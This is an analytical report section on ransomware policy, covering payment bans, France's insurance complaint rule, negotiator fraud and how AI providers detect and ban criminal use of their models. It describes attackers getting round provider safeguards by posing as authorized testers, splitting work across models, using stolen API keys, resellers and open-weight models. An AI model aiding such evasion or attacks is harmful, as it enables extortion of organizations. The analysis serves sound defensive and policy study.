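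A small company that can't recover its data may go bankrupt. KNP Logistics, a British transport group, blamed an attack for its 2023 insolvency, in which more than 700 people lost their jobs. The Home Office accepts that banning everyone from paying could hurt small firms most, because some have no backups and can't afford specialists. The current plan avoids this by letting most small firms pay, but they remain profitable targets, and some criminals who stop attacking public bodies because of the ban may attack them instead.

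### Sanctions, state bans and reporting rules

The United States already bans Americans from paying people or groups under sanctions, and the Treasury can penalize even a victim who did not know the recipient was under sanctions. In guidance from September 2021, the Treasury promised to treat a prompt report to the police as a significant reason for leniency.

Criminals' reactions suggest that these rules matter to them. After the United States imposed sanctions on the Russian group Evil Corp in December 2019, the group repeatedly changed the name of its ransomware. The security company Mandiant concluded in 2022 that criminals linked to Evil Corp had also begun using LockBit's ransomware, probably to hide the connection. They would have had little reason to do so unless the sanctions had made victims or payment brokers less willing to pay. But changing a name is easy, which weakens a ban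 that depends on the criminal's identity but not one that depends on the victim's.

Britain has imposed sanctions on 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024. According to RUSI's *UK Sanctions Implementation and Strategy Taskforce*, the government wants sanctions to expose the criminals, make it harder for them to profit, and reduce other criminals' trust in them.

Two American states have bans closer to the British plan. Since late 2021, North Carolina has forbidden state agencies and local governments to pay a ransom or communicate with the attacker. Florida banned payments by state agencies, counties and municipalities in July 2022. In 2019, the Florida cities of Riviera Beach and Lake City had paid ransoms totaling about $1 million.

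Payment bans in Florida and North Carolina did not stop attacks. In 2024 the group RansomHub stole data from Florida's health department and published it. North Carolina's ban also left suppliers free to pay. PowerSchool, a company that stores student records for schools, paid hackers who had stolen them in December 2024, but in May 2025 extortionists used the same data to threaten schools in North Carolina. The state's law bars schools from paying attackers who encrypt their data, but it is less clear whether the law applies to data theft alone. The British ban will cover both encryption and data theft.

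These cases don't show whether the state bans reduced attacks, and the usual data would make that hard to determine. If a state has ten serious attacks on local governments a year, it can easily have seven or thirteen the next year by chance. Leak sites are even less useful because they name victims who don't pay, so a ban that stopped payments without changing the number of attacks would add names and look like a failure. A better test would use police reports to compare attacks on local governments over many years in several states with and without bans.

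Since May 30, 2025, Australia has required businesses with annual turnover above A$3 million to report a ransom payment within 72 hours of making it. These reports can show how much Australian companies pay and which groups receive the money. They can't be used to calculate the share of victims that pay, because companies that refuse to pay don't have to file one. There is also no official count of payments from before the rule, and a later decline in reports could mean that companies are making fewer payments or hiding more of them.

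The British plan would produce better data because it would require medium and large organizations to report attacks whether or not they paid. The government currently knows very little. In the 2025 assessment, it estimated that between 858 and 13,002 private organizations would report each year under a universal duty.

Existing records also vary too much to serve as a baseline. Britain's data protection regulator received 173 reports of ransomware in the first quarter of 2023, 511 in the second and 211 in the third. The Home Office acknowledges that it may be unable to measure any fall in payments because it has no reliable starting figure. It could partly fix this by starting the reporting duty a year or more before the ban. If both start together, it will be hard to tell whether an increase in reported attacks is due to the ban or to the new duty to report them.

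In 2023, Britain led the widest commitment against ransom payments, a statement by 40 members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative that relevant institutions under their governments would not pay. The initiative is a group of governments that cooperate against ransomware. The pledge is also the weakest commitment, because it is not legally binding and leaves most companies free to pay.

British public bodies have still suffered attacks under this policy. In March 2024, a few months after the pledge, a ransomware group stole and published three terabytes of patient data from NHS Dumfries and Galloway. The attackers may not have known about the policy, or may have expected the health service to break it. The case suggests that a public refusal to pay is not enough to deter attacks, though a law with penalties would be more credible.

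### Italy's freeze on ransom money

Italy has the longest experience with a similar ban. Under a law passed in March 1991, prosecutors must seek to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim, the victim's spouse and relatives who live with them. The law also bans ransom insurance. A judge can allow a payment under police control if it might help catch the kidnappers.

Kidnapping for ransom later became rare in Italy, but it is unclear how much the law contributed. The number of kidnappings peaked at 75 in 1977 and had fallen below 20 a year by the late 1980s, well before the law took effect in 1991. Some prosecutors had also been freezing families' assets since the 1970s, so the practice did not begin with the law. Better policing and long prison sentences could explain much of the decline. Some families may also have stopped reporting kidnappings so that they could pay, which would make the official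 numbers too low.

The Italian law tries to make payment impossible during the crime, while a fine under the British plan would only make it more expensive afterward. The British government could hardly freeze a hospital's bank accounts, because the hospital needs the money to treat patients. A company whose accounts were frozen might collapse before it could recover its files.

Kidnapping is also much harder than cyber extortion. A gang has to choose a rich family, capture someone and keep that person hidden, often for months, within reach of the Italian police. The cost c and the expected penalty e in the payoff formula are therefore high, so even a moderate drop in payments can make the crime unprofitable. An extortionist in Russia has a much lower expected penalty, and software can attack many victims at once. Even if the law did reduce kidnapping in Italy, that is weak evidence of what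 a ban would do to cyber extortion.

### A partial ban when attacks are nearly free

Automation makes it more important that organizations obey a ban. Suppose 25% of the organizations under a ban would pay without it, and the extortionist keeps $90,000 of each payment, as in earlier examples. The last column shows how many of those would-be payers have to obey before attacks on organizations under the ban stop being profitable.

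| Cost per attack | Expected penalty | Break-even payment rate | Would-be payers who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | $0 | 20% | 20% |
| $900 | $0 | 1% | 96% |
| $168 | $0 | 0.2% | 99% |
| $168 | $4,500 | 5.2% | 79% |

*The $168 is the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in the Zero Energy test, which did not include the extortion itself. The other figures are invented.*

A payment ban might reach 96% compliance among public bodies, because auditors check their accounts. That rate would be much harder to reach among thousands of private companies, some of which face bankruptcy if they refuse to pay. If each attack costs $168, a few secret payments or approved exceptions could keep the whole group of covered organizations profitable to attack.

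When attacks take little effort, attackers also have no reason to choose between victims. An affiliate with time for only 20 attacks will avoid public bodies if private firms are more likely to pay. One who can run AI agents against every network within reach may attack a council too, on the small chance that it pays or that its data will sell. Negotiation may still take a person's time, but the affiliate can skip it after learning that the ban covers the victim. By then, an agent like JadePuffer's may already have encrypted the council's files or deleted its databases.

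A penalty for the attacker restores some of the deterrence. In the last row of the table, an expected penalty of $4,500 per target lowers the obedience needed to deter attacks from 99% to 79%. The penalty also gives an extortionist a reason to program agents to avoid hospitals and councils, since attacking them would risk arrest with little chance of payment. An AI agent could check each target at almost no cost, but only if it can recognize which organizations the ban covers. The government's secret list would make it harder to tell which infrastructure operators are covered.

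## Insurance rules: France's reporting condition

Under the British plan, most private companies could still pay a ransom. Those with insurance usually need the insurer's consent before they can claim the money back, so insurers can influence payments without a ban. Since April 2023, France has allowed businesses that suffer a cyberattack to claim on their insurance only if they file a criminal complaint within 72 hours.

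### What a policy pays for

A cyber policy typically pays for investigators, data recovery, lawyers and the income a company loses while its systems are down. Many policies also provide a negotiator, and some reimburse the ransom.

*Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, a 2021 game-theory paper, argues that insurance does nothing about the incentives behind ransomware, because it eases the victim's burden while the attacker still gets paid. This is a fair objection to ransom cover, but recovery cover can have the opposite effect. Let L be the cost of recovering without a key, x the share of that cost that the insurer reimburses, and y the share of the ransom R that it reimburses. A victim who considers only its own money, and trusts the key to work, pays when

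(1 − y)·R ≤ (1 − x)·L

The table uses the company from the first section, which would lose $400,000 by rebuilding its systems and faces a demand for $150,000.

| Policy | Recovery covered (x) | Ransom covered (y) | Highest ransom the victim would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | $400,000 |
| Equal cover | 80% | 80% | $400,000 |
| Better cover for the ransom | 60% | 90% | $1,600,000 |
| Recovery only | 80% | 0% | $80,000 |

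*All figures are invented.*

With recovery-only cover, the company would refuse the $150,000 demand. With better cover for the ransom, it would accept a demand four times its actual loss, which is why insurers require their consent to any payment. In that case the insurer would pay either 90% of the ransom or $240,000 toward recovery, so it would agree to a ransom of up to about $267,000.

Requiring the insurer's consent keeps the ransom below the cost of the claim but does not stop payment. If the ransom is $150,000, the insurer with better ransom cover saves $105,000 when its client pays. An insurer that covers only recovery saves more, because it avoids a $320,000 claim and pays none of the ransom. Such an insurer has to fund recovery promptly, or its client may give up and pay.

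### From AXA's halt to a complaint within 72 hours

In April 2021, Guillaume Poupard, then head of the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, criticized some insurers' role in ransom payments at a Senate hearing. The next month, the French insurer AXA stopped offering ransom reimbursement in new policies in France but continued to cover recovery. The change moved customers toward the last row of the table, but it applied only to AXA's new policies in France, and no published figures show whether its customers paid ransoms less often.

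Valéria Faure-Muntian, a member of parliament, wanted every insurer to take the same approach. Her October 2021 report, *La cyber-assurance*, recommended a legal ban on covering or reimbursing ransoms, according to a note by the employers' federation MEDEF (2023).

Parliament chose a reporting condition instead. The government's bill covered only insurance for ransom payments, as the law professor Touzain (2023) explains. One version required a complaint within 24 hours of the attack and before any payment. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, proposed extending the duty to every insurance payout after a cyberattack and removing the mention of ransoms.

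The deadline grew from 24 hours in the Senate to 48 in committee and finally to 72. Supporters of the 72-hour deadline argued in another Assemblée nationale amendment that victims also had to notify both the data protection regulator and ANSSI, and sometimes the health authorities, and that 72 hours would keep these reports consistent.

The rule took effect on April 24, 2023, according to Service-Public's *Cyberattack in the course of the professional activity* (2023). It covers companies, associations, public bodies and self-employed people, but not private individuals. French Business Law's *Article L12-10-1* specifies that the reporting period starts when the victim learns of the breach, so a company that has only just discovered an old intrusion does not lose its cover because of the delay.

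The French Treasury (DG Trésor) explains how the condition works in its *FAQ sur l'obligation de dépôt de plainte en cas de cyberattaque*. A victim who misses the deadline loses compensation for the attack. The victim has to file the complaint at a police station or by writing to the prosecutor, because online complaints are available only for certain offenses. Calling the police or using the government's online help service does not count. Emergency assistance cover is exempt, so a company can call in specialists at the insurer's expense before filing a complaint.

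### What the complaint changes

The French law gives an insured victim a reason to report a ransom payment, but not to refuse to pay. Suppose the company in the example has a policy that reimburses 90% of the ransom. If it pays $150,000 secretly, it bears the full cost. If it files a complaint and claims on the policy, it bears $15,000. Reporting therefore saves the company $135,000, but the extortionist receives $150,000 either way.

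The early version would have required the complaint before the payment, giving the police a chance to advise the victim or trace the money from the start. The final rule lets a victim pay on the first day and file the complaint on the third, so a victim could meet a deadline like GTG-2002's before reporting the attack.

Any effect on the extortionist must come mainly through the expected penalty e. If a complaint raised the chance of losing $450,000 from 0.1% to 0.2% per target, e would rise from $450 to $900. For an attack that costs $900 and brings in $90,000 per payment, the break-even payment rate would rise from 1.5% to 2%. But the rule applies only to victims with policies under French law, so the increase would be much smaller for an international group.

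Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of whether the law changed ransom payments. *Loi Lopmi* (Sorribes and Ramos-Guerrero, 2024), a legal review by two lawyers, described the law's application as difficult after one year but did not study payments. Insurers could provide better evidence by using their claims files to compare how the share of ransomware claims that included a ransom changed after April 2023 in France and in neighboring countries.

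The main criticism comes from Amrae, an association of corporate risk managers, which says 72 hours is too short to work out how an attack has affected a company and its subsidiaries (Fenoll and George, 2026, *Le délai de déclaration d'une cyberattaque devient la clé de l'indemnisation*). Amrae also says that companies now file complaints only to keep their cover, that minor cases may overwhelm prosecutors, and that the rule sometimes leads companies to insure outside France. The Treasury confirms that the duty does not apply to a policy governed by foreign law when the attack happens abroad.

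Amrae proposed starting the 72 hours when the company notifies its insurer. It argued that complaints would then be more detailed and useful to investigators. They would also arrive later, when a ransom might already have passed through several wallets. Amrae's members would benefit from the looser deadline, but its concern about quality matters, because a hurried form with no evidence does little to raise e. A short alert on the first day, followed by a full complaint, would give the police early notice and then the details, much like the 72-hour and 28-day reports in Britain's 2025 plan.

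The change was proposed in a cybersecurity bill, which the Assembly passed by 464 votes to 64 on November 17, 2026, according to LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026). The two houses still have to agree on a common text, so the existing deadline remains in force.

### Do insured victims pay more?

The most detailed estimates come from *Ransomware Economics* (2023), in which Meurs and colleagues analyzed the 481 Dutch attacks described in the first section. Their two-step statistical model estimates what makes a victim pay separately from what determines the sum. In a combined estimate, a factor that doubles the ransom could look the same as one that doubles the number of payers.

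| Factor | Association with paying | Association with the sum paid |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | No clear difference | 2.8 times higher |
| Data theft | No clear difference | 5.5 times higher |
| Recoverable backups | 27.4 times less likely | – |

These results are correlations. Companies that buy insurance may be richer or more dependent on their computers, and a statistical model can adjust only for differences recorded in the files. The estimates of the sum paid are also based on only 119 victims who paid. With so few payers, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of insurance on the decision to pay. Ransom cover might also make some clients pay while recovery cover lets others refuse, so that the two effects cancel out.

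If insurance caused the higher sums, it would raise a ransom of $150,000 to $420,000. An extortionist who keeps 60% of each ransom and spends $18,000 per attack would then break even if about 7% of victims paid, down from 20%.

Such an effect is plausible because an insurance policy can remove much of a criminal's doubt about the most a victim would pay. In Cartwright and colleagues' kidnapping game, the criminal earns less when that doubt is present. *Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of the ransomware group's leaked negotiations, found that affiliates examined stolen files to judge what a victim could pay. One affiliate cited a victim's bank balance. Several times, affiliates pointed to the victims' own insurance contracts and noted that the policy could cover the cost.

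Language models make such documents easier to find. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware & Cyber Threat Insights Report* (2026) describes criminals using models to analyze stolen data and personalize negotiations. A company can easily keep its policy off the network, but invoices and emails may still reveal that it has one.

RUSI's *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (2023) found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay than uninsured ones, which is consistent with the Dutch result. It accepted that criminals use stolen policies as leverage but said it was an overstatement that they deliberately hunt for insured organizations. This fits with most attackers choosing victims opportunistically.

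Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports GuidePoint's negotiation cases for the third quarter of 2026. These more recent cases show how victims' decisions have changed, but not whether insurance changed them.

| | Jul–Sep 2025 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation cases | 18 | 29 |
| Share of these clients that paid | 50% | Just under 21% |
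| Implied number of payers | 9 | 6 |
| Average payment | $240,000 | $321,000 |
| Average income per case | $120,000 | About $66,000 |

The extortionists' average income per case fell by about 45%, but their total income from these clients fell by only about 11%, from $2.16 million to roughly $1.93 million, because there were more cases. The samples are small, so the true payment rates for similar victims could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 71% in 2025 and from 10% to 38% in 2026. GuidePoint also sees mainly severe cases.

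Many of GuidePoint's clients have cyber insurance, but the company has not published separate payment rates for insured and uninsured clients. The fall could therefore reflect stricter insurers, better backups, less damaging thefts or chance. Coveware has also recorded falling payment rates among its own clients, over a longer period.

### Backups as a condition of cover

Insurers could reduce payments most by ensuring that clients can recover. In the Dutch study, recoverable backups had a much stronger association with the decision to pay than insurance did. If half of the victims without such backups paid, a 27.4-fold reduction would mean that about 2% of victims with them paid, or 3.5% if the figure compares odds rather than probabilities. The true effect may be smaller, because companies with tested backups probably also have better staff and suffer less damage.

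Loupia (2026), in *Assurance cyber*, reports that French insurers now demand specific technical safeguards before they sign a contract and refuse to compensate companies that lack them. Loupia warns that unprepared small and medium-sized businesses may soon be unable to get insurance at all. Demanding safeguards before signing gives a company a reason to install them. Refusing a claim after an attack can work against the insurer's aim, because a company with neither backups nor money for recovery may find that paying the ransom is its cheapest option.

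Small companies are most likely to be in that position. In Sophos's international survey, 34% of organizations with 100 to 250 employees stopped an attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. If insurers turn away the weakest applicants, average security among their clients improves even if no company changes its behavior. This makes it hard to attribute any difference between insured and uninsured victims to insurance itself.

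American survey results also suggest that having backups is not enough to prevent payment. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the U.S. 2026* (2026), 60% of organizations used backups to recover encrypted data, up from 43% a year earlier, but 56% paid and got data back, up from 53%. If both percentages describe the same group, at least 16% used backups and also paid.

A victim may do both because its backup is incomplete or restoring everything would take too long. A victim may also pay to keep stolen files from being published, which a backup can't prevent. GuidePoint puts tracked payments to ShinyHunters, which mainly steals data without encrypting it, at about $600,000 per victim in 2026.

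A useful insurance condition would therefore require a company to show it can restore its most important systems within a set time, and to limit how much sensitive data a thief can reach. French law may soon impose some of this. The cybersecurity bill would raise the number of organizations with stronger security duties from 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000, and the European directive it implements covers backup management.

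### What kidnap insurers do differently

Italy banned ransom insurance in its 1991 kidnapping law, but the economist Anja Shortland argues in *Kidnap* (2019) that insurers can hold ransoms down. A few specialist insurers, centered on Lloyd's of London, dominate the business. They require clients to keep their coverage secret and send experienced negotiators when someone is kidnapped. The negotiators bargain slowly, because a quick, generous payment would lead kidnappers to expect more next time.

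The incentive to coordinate depends on how much of the future harm an insurer bears. Suppose paying a cyber ransom saves an insurer $250,000 now but helps finance attacks that will cost all insurers $2 million. An insurer with 5% of the market would bear $100,000 of that, so it gains by paying, while one with 20% would bear $400,000 and do better to refuse. Smaller insurers could reach the same result by agreeing on common rules, but each would be tempted to break them when a client faced a large loss.

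Cyber insurers could share records of ransom prices and broken promises, and evidence about which groups' decryption keys work. They could also require a negotiator to document that the client had considered every way to recover without paying. RUSI found that insurers have considerable power over the specialists they appoint, but that the lack of clear negotiation protocols made it hard to develop shared practices.

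Even well-coordinated cyber insurers would have a weaker bargaining position than kidnap insurers. A kidnapper has to guard and feed a hostage while the police search, so delay hurts both sides. After a ransomware attack, delay hurts mainly the victim. If a company loses $25,000 a day and bargains for ten days to cut the ransom by $100,000, it ends up $150,000 worse off. When a policy covers lost income, the insurer pays much of that loss, so it also has a reason to settle quickly.

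Keeping the insurance policy secret is also harder, since the criminal may already have a copy. Unlike a kidnapper who returns a hostage, a thief who sells silence can always keep a copy of the data. Insurers can therefore use more of the kidnap business's methods when the criminal is selling a decryption key, because a client with working backups can wait and the negotiator can demand a test decryption. For stolen data, insurers acting together might do better by refusing to reimburse payments for silence, while covering the legal and notification costs that follow publication.

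### Negotiators who worked with the attackers

An insurer's limit helps in bargaining only if the extortionist doesn't know it. Angelo Martino, a negotiator at the American company DigitalMint, passed clients' insurance limits and negotiating positions to affiliates of the ransomware group BlackCat. Five of those clients paid a total of $75.3 million between April and September 2023, according to CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*.

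In one case, Martino's client was a hospitality company. He told an affiliate that its insurer "was only approving small accounts" and advised him to keep rejecting offers until Martino learned the maximum. Martino then offered $1 million in the official chat and pleaded that the company was losing money. The affiliate replied that he knew what the company could pay and told it to contact its insurer. The company eventually paid nearly $16.5 million.

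The other four payments ranged from $213,000 to nearly $26.8 million, which a nonprofit paid. No one can tell how much less the five would have paid with an honest negotiator, because BlackCat could have learned some of the same facts from stolen files. But Martino also knew what the client and its insurer had decided during the negotiation, which files stolen earlier could not have contained.

Martino received a 70-month prison sentence in July 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* reports that authorities had seized $10 million of his assets. Martino had also worked with two other incident response workers, Kevin Martin and Ryan Goldberg, to deploy BlackCat's ransomware against other victims. The three split their share of one ransom of about $1.2 million. Martin and Goldberg pleaded guilty in December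 2025, according to the department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, and each received four years in prison.

DigitalMint says it knew nothing of the crimes and that Martino used separate channels to hide them. Monitoring the official chat would therefore have revealed little. An insurer could give a dishonest negotiator less to sell by withholding the policy limit and approving one offer at a time. A second firm could also review large settlements before payment.

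CyberScoop describes the case as extreme and rare, but honest negotiators can also have conflicts of interest. A negotiator paid a percentage of the ransom earns more when the client pays more, while one paid a percentage of the discount benefits from an inflated opening demand. A flat fee removes both incentives and gives the negotiator no financial reason to prefer payment over refusal.

### Policies and AI-driven attacks

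Cyber policies generally cover unauthorized access by a person or a program, so they usually cover attacks by AI agents without a special clause. Some insurers have added one anyway. In March 2024, Coalition announced wording for its American and Canadian policies that explicitly includes security failures caused by AI and fraudulent payment instructions that use deepfakes.

An exclusion for AI-driven attacks would be hard to apply, since even Bitdefender could not determine how the 3AM attacker had used a model. It would also leave victims to pay for their own recovery, which would make paying a ransom more attractive.

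War exclusions could cause more disputes. Amrae told Fenoll and George that insurers were adding inconsistent exclusions for state-backed cyberattacks, and that French law requires the insured company to prove that a loss did not result from a foreign war. The committee text published by the Assemblée nationale in September 2025 would reverse this for cyberattacks by requiring the insurer to prove that a foreign war caused the loss. In a case like JadePuffer, where investigators could not see who had instructed the agent, the party with the burden of proof would probably lose.

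AI agents may also increase the number of claims an insurer faces at once. GuidePoint's report cites an attacker who used hundreds of agents against print-management servers and reached 395 organizations in 48 countries, the first 11 within 26 seconds. If one insurer covered 5% of those organizations, it could receive about 20 claims from one campaign. GuidePoint advises insurers and companies to revise risk models that assume attackers are limited by effort. It also expects more losses at smaller organizations, which are often the same small businesses that French insurers are turning away.

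## Detection and bans by AI providers

Insurers usually learn about an attack after it has happened, but an AI provider could find out much earlier because every request to a commercial model passes through its computers. Bans raise the cost per target c, and evidence for the police can raise the expected penalty e. The size of both effects depends on how soon the provider notices and how easily the criminal can switch to another model.

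### How providers find criminal use

Providers automate much of their screening with classifiers, programs that estimate whether a request or conversation belongs to a forbidden category. On its most capable models, Anthropic blocks requests for ransomware development or mass data theft as they arrive, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026).

Providers also examine how an account behaves and where it connects from. In October 2024, a North Korean hacking group opened four accounts with Anthropic, using network addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported. Anthropic's automated checks banned two of the accounts before the group sent any prompts, and the group abandoned the other two. The bans kept the group off Claude, but outside researchers say its campaign went on to compromise more than 140 victims.

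Investigators look for misuse that the automatic checks miss. Anthropic's Clio tool finds patterns across many conversations while protecting users' privacy. It led the company to a Russian-speaking developer who was using Claude to write malware.

Other cases start outside the provider. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* explains that the company discovered the malware-testing workshop with a dozen AI agents after an unfamiliar device in a customer's network set off security alerts. Some of the agents ran on Claude, and Sophos contacted Anthropic about its findings, according to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026). Criminals also reveal their own activity. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes banned accounts whose users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminal groups.

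### What the ban on GTG-2002 could still prevent

Anthropic found GTG-2002, the criminal behind the 2025 Claude Code campaign, through what it calls ad hoc threat hunting. No routine alarm had stopped the campaign before investigators went looking. By the time they found it, the actor had stolen records and placed ransom notes on victims' machines, and the campaign had potentially affected at least 17 organizations.

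Banning the accounts could not undo any of this, because the actor still had the data and could negotiate with victims or publish it without Claude. The ban could protect only organizations that the actor had not yet attacked. At a rate of 17 organizations a month, if the actor needed two weeks to rebuild, the ban would have prevented about eight attacks, unless the actor carried them out later.

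Anthropic also began developing a classifier for this type of activity, added another detection method to its standard enforcement, and shared technical traces of the attacks with partners. According to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*, the company did not specify how the new method works. Secrecy makes sense because criminals can read these reports, but it prevents outsiders from judging the method. Anthropic's account of the case also omits how long it took to detect the actor and how many innocent users the new classifier would flag.

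Later cases don't show whether the new detectors worked. In 2026 Anthropic reported that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters had used Claude for the same kind of data extortion. The detectors may have missed this activity for a while, or they may be how Anthropic found it.

Anthropic banned GTG-5004, who sold AI-written ransomware, and introduced new ways to detect people uploading, changing or generating malware on its service. But ransomware that the seller had already delivered would keep working without Claude.

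### Aurora's six weeks with Cursor

The Aurora affiliate's recorded sessions with Cursor's agent span about six weeks, longer than GTG-2002's reported month of attacks, and the affiliate was still using Cursor in July. The operators posed as authorized security testers, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. A provider may have closed some of their accounts without announcing it, but the case became public because the criminals left a server exposed.

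Sophos found that Aurora's operators at first used Anthropic's models almost exclusively. Markovic reports that they later added Cursor's own model and models from xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. Sophos thinks the change may have come when the operators moved from building tools to breaking into networks, so it isn't evidence that they were trying to avoid bans, though it does show that switching models takes little effort.

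Attackers who use several models also divide the evidence among the models' developers. Cursor could in principle see a whole session, but each developer would see only the requests sent to its own model. A request to list a user's permissions looks harmless to a developer that can't see the stolen login sent earlier to a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company increasingly encountered malicious users who appeared to be working with several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such users may choose different models for different stages of their work.

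### What providers have disclosed

The largest published set of bans covers 832 Anthropic accounts involved in malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues chose these accounts from a larger number of bans because their records were detailed enough to classify. They scored each account for how much risk the AI's help had created. The share that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

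The 832 accounts belonged to spies and other attackers as well as extortionists. Most used Claude to prepare attacks, and about 69% used it to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, and these had some of the highest risk scores.

OpenAI's disclosures contain less about extortion. In the 2025 case above, its users tried to develop programs to steal passwords and control other people's computers, which can support extortion but also many other crimes. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers bans on fraud networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Its June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, is entirely about propaganda.

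Detection times are rarely published, but the length of the known activity gives a rough idea.

| Case | Length of known activity |
|---|---|
| North Korean group, 2024 | Banned before the first prompt |
| ShinyHunters affiliate using one stolen key | About three weeks |
| GTG-2002 | About a month or longer |
| Hacktivist using stolen keys, 2026 | A month |
| Aurora affiliate using Cursor | At least six weeks |
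| Chinese group attacking Vietnamese organizations | Nine months |

These only approximate detection times, because a provider may notice an account early and watch it, and a criminal may stop before anyone notices. They are still long compared with the attacks. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. Another used a single stolen developer login to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Unless a provider blocks such an attack while it is happening, a ban can protect only later victims.

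Anthropic says it shared what it learned with authorities in both its 2025 and 2026 extortion cases. It also contacted victims in the ShinyHunters cases. That contact could directly affect whether victims pay, because a provider's records may show what the criminal took. Knowing what was taken helped MOVEit victims refuse to pay. Anthropic does not say whether any of the victims it contacted had received a demand or paid one.

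All of this measures activity and doesn't show that extortionists earned less. Anthropic generally thinks that AI autonomy cuts attackers' costs but leaves potential payoffs largely unchanged. This is a judgment rather than a measurement of ransoms, and it fits poorly with the case of GTG-2002, who used Claude to work out how much each victim could pay.

A provider could test whether a ban reduces a criminal's income by comparing payments before and after the ban. If a model writes ransom notes that include a payment address, the provider can give the address to a company that traces cryptocurrency, as CloudSEK did in the Aurora case. However, a criminal can use a new address for each victim, which limits this method.

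### Security work that looks the same

Companies pay professionals to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. These testers ask models for much the same help as criminals do. Of the 832 banned accounts, 84% had used Claude to evade security software, which a tester may also need to do. About 80% had misused Claude Code, a tool for ordinary programming.

The problem is worse because criminals are rare. If 100 of a service's million accounts belong to extortionists, a classifier that catches 90% of them and mistakenly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 90 extortionists' accounts and 9,999 others.

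| Method | Extortionists flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent classifiers that must agree | 81 | 100 | 45% |

*All figures are invented.*

If the provider banned every account that the single classifier flagged, it would ban 111 innocent customers for each extortionist. Requiring a second, independent signal, such as a connection through a known criminal server, would remove nearly all of these errors and miss only nine more extortionists. But two signals are rarely fully independent. For example, a security tester may trigger both because the work involves attack tools and unusual network connections.

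Providers can't reliably identify the most dangerous accounts by counting the attack techniques they use. The spies in Anthropic's November 2025 case received the maximum risk score of 100, yet they used 30 known techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Unlike those accounts, they used software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence without a person. Anthropic is therefore developing detectors for that kind of automation. Legitimate testers also automate their work, so Anthropic will still need another way to tell whether the target has agreed to the test.

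Sometimes a conversation with an AI model contains no sign of the crime. Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on a network of deceptive dating apps that had talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The apps' instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed that users were paying because they believed the personas were human. A blackmailer who uses a model only to translate messages or keep a conversation going could be just as hard to recognize.

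### Stolen keys, resellers and models on private computers

A criminal can avoid some of these checks by using someone else's account. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a stolen API key, the password-like code that lets a company's software use a model, or use it to get free computing and hide their identity. The provider's records link the attack to the key's legitimate owner.

A hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organizations, switching between several stolen keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. GTG-50020, which also extorted companies, automatically moved its attacks onto a victim's keys as soon as it had stolen them. Banning an account whose keys were stolen cuts off the criminal but also an innocent customer, who may need the service for its own products.

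Resellers also hide users by buying or stealing access in bulk and selling it to people the provider has banned or does not serve. Their customers risk being cheated. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' logins to sell to other resellers.

Banned users can return quickly through these channels. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave biology researchers covert access to its models. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under fresh identities. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool. Neither case involved extortion, and a lone extortionist may have fewer spare accounts, but could buy access from the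 same kinds of reseller without having to build a network.

AI providers cannot detect or ban people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Anthropic closed the account of a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local computers with a local model, so the ban stopped further design work but did not affect the system. An extortionist could likewise write tools with a commercial model and then run the attacks on an open-weight one, as the Ransomware 3.0 prototype did in the lab.

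### Identity checks and vetted access

Providers have responded by checking who their users are. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity verification for organizations that build software on its models. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) reports that Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research company Gartner, called the measure a "baby step" and warned that it could create a false sense of security.

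OpenAI has since linked what its models will do to who is using them. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that access to advanced cyber abilities should grow with trust and validation. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards, while approved defenders get fewer refusals. OpenAI evaluates applicants to its Daybreak program on identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program similarly lets defenders continue work that the company would otherwise restrict.

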